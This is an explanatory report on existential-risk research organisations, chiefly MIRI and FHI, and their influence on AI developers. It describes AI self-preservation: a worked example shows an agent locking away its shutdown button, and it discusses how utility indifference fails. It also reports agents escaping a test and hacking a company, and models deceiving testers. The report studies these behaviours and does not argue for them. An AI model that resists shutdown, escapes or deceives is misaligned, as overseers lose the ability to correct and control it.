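# Existential-risk research organisations and their influence on AI developers

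## What these organisations are and how they can affect a developer

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic, or the creation of AI systems that people cannot control. A handful of small organisations built the field, and AI has taken up a growing share of their work. None of them trains the most capable AI models. To change how those models turn out, they have to change what somebody else does. Six have a long record of trying:

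| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Host institution | Main funders | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | None; independent, in Berkeley, California | Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz, individual donors | Operating in 2026; calls for AI development to stop |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
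| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | None; a charity acts as its fiscal sponsor | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Operating in 2026 under Baum |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn, Martin Rees | University of Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Operating, within a larger Cambridge institute |
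| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | None | Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn | Operating; grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | Operating in 2025 |

These organisations are small. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much of the work, once surveyed the groups concerned with global catastrophes and found FHI and MIRI the largest, at about $1.1 million a year each. Both later grew. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a closing history by one of the institute's researchers, puts FHI's peak at around 40 staff, just before the pandemic. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and projected a median budget of $8 million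 for 2026. CSER's *About us* lists a full-time team of fourteen. GCRI never had more than five core members, and in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) Baum wrote that he was the only one left and had considered disbanding it. He carried on, and Baum (2026) lists a new co-authored report from that August.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. That potential could be lost even if people survive, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (E-International Relations, 2022) notes that researchers still disagree about which dangers qualify, though most count AI. GCRI uses the broader term global catastrophic risk, which includes events that badly harm civilisation worldwide without ending it.

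Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes it as AI that could pursue virtually any goal more effectively than people can.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The six organisations mostly use the word in this sense, but other researchers use it differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) contrast AI safety researchers, who treat alignment as a problem of control, with AI ethics researchers, who treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values a system serves. The two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and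 a language model to identify 6,442 safety and ethics papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that about 83% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same category.

Pueyo, an ecologist, has a more basic objection to the usual framing. He imagines a world that has solved the technical side of alignment, where competing firms run AI systems that serve each firm's growth. The firms that retain the most earnings outgrow the rest, so wages and payouts to owners both shrink towards the minimum, and the rich end up about as exposed as everyone else. The scenario leaves out almost all political restraint on markets, which is a major omission. Still, if he is right, a company could follow all the available alignment advice and still build something catastrophic.

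In this report, a developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Developer practice means the company's research, training, testing, release decisions, written policies and corporate governance, so a chief executive's speech about extinction does not by itself count as a change in practice.

### Where the worry came from

The central argument is older than any of the organisations. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how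 to keep it under control. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that named and roughly classified existential risks, listing badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war and engineered disease. In one of his examples, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Sandberg traces the systematic study of existential risk to Bostrom's early papers.

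People who accept this history still reach different conclusions. MIRI now holds that building superintelligence would lead to extinction by default, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Baum finds it unlikely that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will soon take over the world, though with "some worrying uncertainty". MIRI and Baum's organisation would therefore ask different things of a developer.

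### Effective altruism and the recurring funders

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford, and has supplied the organisations with many of their staff and much of their money. Its interest in extinction rests on an expected-value calculation. If the future could hold ten trillion people, an action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives in expectation, which few charities could match. The conclusion depends on giving future people the same weight as living ones, and on trusting estimates of very small changes in probability. Critics whom Roytburg and Miller cite also object that the focus on remote catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already does, mostly to people with little power.

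Open Philanthropy is one of two funders that recur among these organisations. Renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Until 2016, FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School (60%), the reinsurer Amlin (20%) and private donors (20%). Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, by Sandberg's account. MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Early in 2026 Moskovitz gave MIRI another $10 million, more than five times what about 350 individual donors had contributed to its year-end appeal, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

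The other is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He helped found CSER and FLI, and his donation set CSER up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants are smaller and more widely spread. By mid-2022 the fund had given MIRI nearly $900,000. EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* reports that it gave GCRI nearly $450,000, and EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* reports that it gave CSER over $200,000.

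The six organisations are less independent of one another than they appear, because they share donors and have shared staff. For example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who administered FHI, became CSER's founding executive director. If two of these organisations give a developer the same advice, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

### Five channels of influence

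A channel of influence is a route from an organisation to a developer. There are five:

1. Ideas. Researchers at the organisation publish a concept, an argument or a technical problem, and people at the developer take it up in their own work.
2. Staff. People who trained at the organisation, or who absorbed its views, take jobs at the developer and argue for those views from inside.
3. Money and board seats. A donor or investor from the organisation's circle puts money into the developer and gains a vote on its decisions, or at least a hearing.
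4. Jointly written documents. People from both sides draft a paper, a set of principles or a standard, and outsiders can then hold the developer to what it signed.
5. Public pressure and law. The organisation persuades journalists, voters or legislators, who make the developer's current practice costly or illegal.

Influence through ideas is probably the most cited channel and the hardest to establish. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper written partly by Google and OpenAI staff, set out five research problems for machine learning. Roytburg and Miller trace the paper to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and they connect one of the five problems, harmful side effects, to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The two ideas are similar, but similarity alone does not show influence, since an engineer can notice that machines have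 side effects without having read any philosophy.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) offers a theory of the staff channel that combines two ideas from social science. The first is the epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and policy aims. Such networks tend to be persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, and when the experts have access to decision-makers and are more united than their opponents. The second is bargaining power. Skilled AI researchers were scarce, so a company had a lot to lose by angering them.

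Belfield's main example is Google. In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department AI programme. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. By August staff had a new cause for protest, Google's secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two employees complained that relying on staff revolts was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

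Belfield worked at CSER and had some reason to favour activism, but the dates are on the public record. The episode shows that staff can change what a developer does. It is not evidence that the six organisations had influence, because the people who changed Google's course were its own employees. An organisation that claims influence through staff has to show that its people or arguments influenced those staff. The theory also has a weakness, which Belfield partly anticipates, because researchers have bargaining power only while they are hard to replace.

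Baum has changed his mind about his own profession. He now writes that experts like him cut citizens out by taking neutral technical advice straight to officials, which left no organised public to push back when officials went wrong. He prefers mass campaigns, citing the nuclear arms-control movement of the 1980s and present opposition to data centres, which he says is already hurting AI companies' business. He concedes that campaigns can choose the wrong targets, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

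### A test for claims of influence

It is usually easy to show that an organisation had contact with a developer, and much harder to show that the contact changed anything. Five questions help to separate the two:

1. Is there a documentary trail? Dated emails, minutes, grant records, drafts or citations should connect the organisation to the decision.
2. Did events happen in the right order? The organisation must have acted before the developer decided.
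3. Does the developer acknowledge it? Someone who took part in the decision should credit the organisation on the record.
4. What are the rival explanations? A law, a customer, a competitor, a scandal or the staff's own convictions might have produced the same decision.
5. What is the counterfactual? The organisation's counterfactual influence is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done had the organisation not existed.

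Public records often settle the first two. Acknowledgement needs more care, because a developer benefits from thanking a respected institute but may also prefer to present an outsider's idea as its own. The organisations also have an interest in who gets credit. Sandberg admits that his account of FHI's work may look like claiming credit, and says that on many topics FHI's outside associates did most of the work of building the field.

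An invented case shows how misleading the first three questions can be. In March an institute called Northgate publishes a paper in which it urges developers to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In May two Northgate researchers present the paper at the offices of a developer called Calder. In November Calder adopts a new policy that makes the test a condition of release, citing the paper and thanking both researchers by name. There is a trail from the paper to the policy, the paper came first, and Calder has acknowledged Northgate's contribution.

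But Calder's own security team had drafted a plan for the same test in January, two months before the paper came out. Management approved the budget in February and set a start date of the following January. Then in July a government customer wrote the test into a large contract. These are strong rival explanations, but they don't rule Northgate out, because a decision can have several causes. Without Northgate, Calder would still have had the plan, the budget and the customer, and would have started testing by January at the latest. Northgate changed some wording and brought the test forward by two months at most. Those two months would matter a great deal if Calder had a dangerous model due out in December. If it didn't, the claim that Northgate gave Calder its testing policy is false, even if the policy's citations suggest otherwise.

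A private conversation can change a decision without leaving any record, so it would also be a mistake to treat a claim that fails the first three questions as refuted rather than unproven.

The counterfactual also gives odd results when several organisations push the same way. Suppose Calder had no plan of its own, and Northgate and a second institute gave it the same advice, which would have been enough coming from either one. Removing just one institute would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual influence of zero, yet without both there would be no test. The six real organisations share many donors and staff, so it makes sense to ask the fifth question about them as a group as well as one at a time.

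## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from building AI to opposing it

MIRI is the oldest of the six organisations, and its original aim was roughly the opposite of its current one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a 20-year-old self-taught writer on AI, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted this machine as soon as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 history of its strategy, they assumed that anything more intelligent than people would also be more moral.

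Yudkowsky dropped the assumption once he tried to work out how to give such a machine its goals. A machine can be extremely good at reaching a goal that nobody would want it to have, and hurrying to build that machine is a mistake. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to "around 2003", while Wikipedia gives 2005, the year the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither date is exact, because Yudkowsky published a long technical document called *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, so he already thought that somebody had to design the goals, and the institute kept its original mission on its tax forms until 2006.

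After the turn, the institute still planned to build a smarter-than-human AI itself. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky reasoned that somebody had to build a Friendly AI, and that "someone" was the institute. New bylaws in 2013 put research, awareness and advice first, but still allowed the institute, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". So for its first decade or so, MIRI's influence over other people's AI projects was at most a side effect of what it was trying to do.

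### Recruiting, then mathematics

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly tried to create a community of people who could work on the problem. Hardly anyone was working on it, and Yudkowsky thought that most people reasoned too badly about such questions to be much use. So he wrote the Sequences, several hundred essays on probability, self-deception and how to change one's mind. They appeared first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site he started. LessWrong became the home of what its members call the rationalist community, and alignment researchers, including some who work for AI developers, still publish and argue there.

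The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where researchers met futurists and investors. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel around the time of the 2010 summit. Thiel was by then a regular donor to the institute and had matched $100,000 of other people's gifts over the winter of 2005–06.

In 2013, after consulting about twenty advisers, the institute gave up most of this. It had sold the Summit, spun off its rationality training and changed its name, and it now put nearly all its effort into mathematics. Its programme, agent foundations, studied how an idealised agent should reason about a copy of itself, a successor more intelligent than it is, or a mathematical claim it hasn't yet proved. MIRI was betting that if nobody could describe an aligned agent even assuming unlimited computing power, nobody would build one by trial and error. Donors backed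 the change. The institute's executive director, Soares (2015), reported that it raised $631,957 from 263 people in the summer of 2015, its largest fundraiser up to then.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

The best-known idea from this period is corrigibility, which comes from a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word. *Corrigibility* describes a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Such an agent doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety mechanisms when they break, or at least reports the fault, and makes sure any successor or helper it builds also stays correctable.

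A capable agent has a reason to violate these demands. Suppose an agent rates outcomes by utility, a number for how well its goals are met. It expects 10 if it keeps running and 3 if someone presses a button that shuts it down, and it puts the chance of a press at 40%. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. It could also lock the door to the room with the button. This would rule out a press, and the effort would lower its utility by 0.5, leaving 9.5. That is more than 7.2, so the agent locks the door. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, because it can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

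Armstrong had already proposed a remedy called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for the utility it loses by being shut down. In this example, the agent receives an extra 7 whenever someone presses the button, so shutdown is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as continuing to run. The agent therefore gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9.5 if it locks the door, so it leaves the door open.

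A fixed payment of 7 works only as long as the other two numbers stay put. If the agent's prospects improve, so that running on is worth 12, shutdown with its bonus is still worth 10 and the agent goes back to guarding the button. If they worsen to 8, shutdown is the better deal, and the agent has a reason to press the button itself or to frighten someone into pressing it. The compensation therefore has to be recalculated for each action the agent considers. Write U_N for the agent's normal utility and U_S for a utility that rewards a clean shutdown. The agent then maximises:

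- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + θ, if somebody does, where θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

E is the expected value given the action under consideration. With this θ, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press.

But indifference is much weaker than corrigibility, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire behind the button has come loose and mending it would lower the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9.9, the agent leaves the wire alone. The same goes for successors. If a helper program is slightly easier to write without a shutdown button, the agent writes it without one.

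The indifferent agent also accepts bad bets. For example, it will take a wager that pays 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 5 if somebody does, even when a 40% chance of a press means the wager loses 1.4 on average. The agent gets 11 without a press, and with a press it gets 3 − 5 = −2, which θ rises to 13 to bring back up to 11. Because θ offsets every loss that follows a press, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and makes no effort to leave things in order for when somebody does.

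Soares and his co-authors saw most of this. They tested several variants, found none that met all their demands, and left "this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open". The scheme is also hard to apply today because it presupposes a utility function that designers can write down and add terms to, and nobody writes the goals of a large language model in that form. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley later tried to derive the same deference from a machine's uncertainty about what people want.

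### How the word reached developers

The earliest clear link is with Google DeepMind. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by DeepMind researcher Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, examines how to stop a system that learns by trial and error from learning to avoid interruption. The joint paper is good evidence of contact and shared interest, but it does not show that DeepMind trained anything differently as a result.

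Anthropic has used the idea of corrigibility in training Claude. Late in 2025 a user recovered a long text from Claude Opus 4.5 describing the character Anthropic wanted the model to have, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on it. The text describes a dial from fully corrigible, where an AI always submits to correction, to fully autonomous, where it relies on its own judgement. Anthropic wanted Claude nearer the corrigible end, but not at it. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 keeps most of the substance, largely under the name "broad safety". Claude is not to undermine the ability of its legitimate overseers to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. It may disagree openly, and it may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, like a conscientious objector, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way.

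The meaning of corrigibility has shifted quite a lot. In 2015 it was a property that someone might prove about an agent from its utility function. At Anthropic it is a disposition that the company describes in plain prose, gives reasons for, and tries to instil by training, with no proof that it holds when it matters. Anthropic's version is also less demanding in one respect. Claude can act as a conscientious objector and decline to help with a correction, as long as it doesn't obstruct the correction, whereas the 2015 paper's ideal was an agent that would repair its own off switch. Anthropic's constitution also has to specify whose corrections count. If thieves steal the model, Claude should stop helping them, a case that the term "programmers" in the 2015 paper did not have to cover.

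Developers' use of the word "corrigibility" is better evidence of MIRI's influence than a similarity of ideas, because hardly anyone would choose that word without having met the 2015 usage, directly or at second hand. The influence could plausibly have spread through staff such as Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic to stress-test its alignment methods. The evidence that MIRI changed what developers wanted is weaker, since a company selling AI would want to be able to retrain and switch off its models anyway. MIRI most likely added the expectation that a capable system will have reasons to resist these interventions, and that its obedience in ordinary use therefore proves little.

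### Two outside reviews

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong in May 2012. It was a long, informal assessment based on the institute's writings and his conversations with its staff and supporters. He thought that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous even in careful hands, since a small error in the goal could be fatal. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, in which a very advanced AI would be a tool that a person consults rather than an agent that acts. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user. He complained that the institute had few endorsements from leading experts, little to show for its years of work, and more confidence in its own rationality than its record supported.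 He wrote that GiveWell had no plans to recommend it.

Yudkowsky answered the part about tools. He argued that a machine has to rank plans to recommend the best one, so somebody must still specify what counts as good. He added that if the plan is beyond human understanding, the person reading it can't check what it would do. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, conceded much of the criticism of the organisation and listed what he was fixing.

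Both men turned out to be partly wrong about tools. A chatbot that answers questions and then stops is closer to Karnofsky's tool than to anything the institute was designing for in 2012. But developers then gave their models the means to act, because people will pay more for finished work than for advice. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind and now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously.

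By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which examined MIRI's research papers more systematically that same year. Its technical advisers studied the papers, and it asked outside academics to review them. The reviewers found the mathematics non-trivial but thought there was little of it. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because of what the institute had done to start the field.

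MIRI disagreed about how promising its agenda was and kept to it. Its best reply was *Logical Induction*, a paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that came out days after the grant. The paper showed how a program can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. The probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, and they are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. Open Philanthropy obtained a very favourable review of the paper from a prominent machine-learning researcher, and in 2017 gave MIRI $3.75 million.

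The later grant doesn't quite overturn the 2016 verdict. Open Philanthropy had doubted that the work was relevant to aligning neural networks, and reviewers can confirm that a theorem is deep without knowing whether it will help with that. No developer is known to train its models with logical induction.

### A secret programme, and its failure

MIRI was moving away from pure theory. In 2017 it hired programmers and began what it later described as "a new engineering-heavy set of alignment research directions". MIRI thought humanity was in an acute period of risk, which a careful project could end by building a minimal AGI, aligned just well enough for a limited task that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. It doubted that anybody could make gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, safe enough for this. Gradient descent gradually adjusts a network's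 millions of internal numbers to reduce its errors, but the network's makers don't know quite how the result works. MIRI wanted different foundations that people could inspect from the start.

In 2018 MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default, for fear that they would help others build AI faster. The secrecy was prudent if that danger was real, but it meant outsiders could no longer judge the work and developers couldn't use it. MIRI had more or less given up the way it had spread its ideas until then.

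MIRI continued to receive funding, including $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in 2020, its largest grant up to then. That December, Soares announced that the push begun in 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI cut back its research and spent the next two years looking for another plan and writing up its reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky gave the fullest statement of these in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that alignment has to work the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a mistake, and that research was nowhere near this standard.

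### From research to a campaign

MIRI changed course in 2023 because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had found the public easier to talk to than it had thought. The chatbots GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which made the remaining time look even shorter. In a poll that autumn, its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years to AGI. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which argued for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Two months later, the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

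In November MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their probability of doom. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as a body that studies technical challenges. A few weeks later MIRI announced that it would now prioritise policy and communications over research. It considered the new plan "very unlikely to save us" but better than any other plan it knew of.

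In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it was aiming for international agreements to "hit the brakes" on the most advanced AI for a very long time. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, attached a dissent to the strategy update. She expected that persuading decision-makers at AI developers would have more effect over the next one to three years than regulation, and she thought that solid, preferably empirical research would persuade them more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A LessWrong commenter worried that if alignment later seemed to make progress, whether real or illusory, MIRI would lose too much credibility to make any other case about AI risk. Someone from MIRI replied that the policy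 did rest on alignment being difficult, and that otherwise he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

The agent foundations team left in 2024. One reader commented on MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) that he had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking with the team he concluded that its members would do better elsewhere than in an organisation "not hopeful about their work". MIRI's tone changed too. Advisers kept telling it to soften its message, and MIRI replied in its communications strategy that only "the full unvarnished message" would move people to take drastic action.

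### The book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares set out this message in full in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow their systems rather than craft them. Training selects whatever internal machinery produces good results, and nobody chooses the drives that come with it. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but produced a species that invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong drives would have no special reason to keep people alive and would need the planet's energy and materials for something else. MIRI (2025) reported that the book was a *New York Times* bestseller and drew praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke.

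Reviewers were more divided. Clara Collier pointed out in the magazine *Asterisk* that the technology had changed completely since Yudkowsky's early writings but his conclusion hadn't. People at MIRI reply that the conclusion never depended on the type of AI, only on how capable it is and how precisely anyone can set its goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's argument can't be falsified. They have a stake in the matter because they founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate all work, but their complaint is fair, though limited. The book's central claim concerns machines that don't exist yet, and if it is right, a decisive test would kill the people running the test. MIRI can point to lesser signs it expected, such as models that deceive their testers, but these also fit a milder view, in which AI systems misbehave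 in ways that people notice and mostly fix.

MIRI rates the risk of extinction from AI unusually high, even compared with other worried researchers. Its governance researcher Aaron Scher told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that AI researchers in one survey put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at about 10%. Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% and hasn't paid into his pension for ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

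MIRI has become clearer about what it wants governments to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by its technical governance team, compares several futures: light regulation like today's, a US project that takes control of AI development worldwide, a stand-off in which countries sabotage each other's projects, and an internationally agreed halt. The team judged the risk acceptable only in the halt. In November 2025 it followed up with a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating on the agreement easier to hide. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, they would keep track of the chips. According to Rahman, a member of the team, owners would have to register any cluster with more computing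 power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Two ordinary servers hold that many, so the rule would also reach universities and small firms. The halt could last for decades. The team believed the scheme would work technically if adopted at once, but admitted that the political will for it didn't exist.

Fundraising gave a rough measure of support for the new strategy. In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million. It raised about 57% of that, with $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but MIRI still counted it as the most successful fundraiser in its history. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million. Together with Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million, this roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI wants the broadest public movement of the six organisations, but it depends mainly on a few large gifts.

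### MIRI in 2026

MIRI used the money to reach people who don't read about AI safety. By the summer it was publishing *AI StopWatch*, a daily news commentary that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction, hoping that readers drawn by the other topics would also read about extinction. MIRI also had an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to organise a global halt, and six new governance papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. In November it launched an advertising campaign that included a film for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the film never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, and so persuades viewers only that extinction would be bad. Another reader thought this was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

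In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By September a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and several chief executives were calling for a slower pace. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described the year since the book as a series of warnings and said that OpenAI had admitted the escape late and played it down. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) urged readers to act on the warning signs at once. In October Soares was asking governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems but let specialised work, such as cancer research, continue. MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun".

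According to MIRI, Anthropic came out in June 2026 in favour of a way to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI had been asking for an off switch since the start of 2024, so the timing and the similarity of the ideas are consistent with MIRI having influenced Anthropic. They don't establish that it did, because many others were asking for something similar, Anthropic didn't credit MIRI, and Anthropic's own employees had enough reasons to be worried that summer. Their aims also differ, since Anthropic would like the option of a temporary pause, while MIRI wants governments to keep a pause in place for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

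On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He argued that this would probably need an international deal, and cited MIRI's draft as one model.

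## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

Unlike MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of a university, and it did little work on AI in its first few years. Nick Bostrom was a young Swedish philosopher at Oxford when he met James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, staff like to say that the institute began when Oxford seated the two men together at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave the university over £70 million, its largest gift up to then, and a small part of it paid for a few people to spend three years on what Bostrom calls "big-picture questions".

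Bostrom hired three researchers, who at first wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg, one of the three, recalls that they sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. They also held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, with Yudkowsky among the speakers, and the next year Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript at an FHI conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman praised it.

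FHI's funding grew after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The Oxford Martin School had given FHI £1.3 million up to 2012 and another £1.2 million for the next two years. Together with gifts from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors, this came to about £4.2 million by 2016. FHI's researchers also won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, about three times what the school, Amlin and the private donors had given in eleven years. FHI never spent much of that grant, because the university soon stopped it from hiring.

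### The two theses of *Superintelligence*

The case for alarm in the book relies on two claims that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already set out. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. The argument runs:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.
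2. This skill can serve any end. A search for the best plan works the same way whether the aim is to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach.
3. So a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that its goals are decent ones.

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it, as many people first assume. Even if there are moral facts, and they motivate anyone who fully grasps them, he thinks a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

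Vincent Müller, who had run FHI's AI conferences, later became a critic. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence requires general intelligence, while the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence requires only instrumental intelligence. They conclude that the two claims can't be combined into a valid argument. The demand for clarity is fair, but the objection can probably be answered, because a machine that was better than people at predicting and planning in every field could take control without evaluating whether its goals were worth having.

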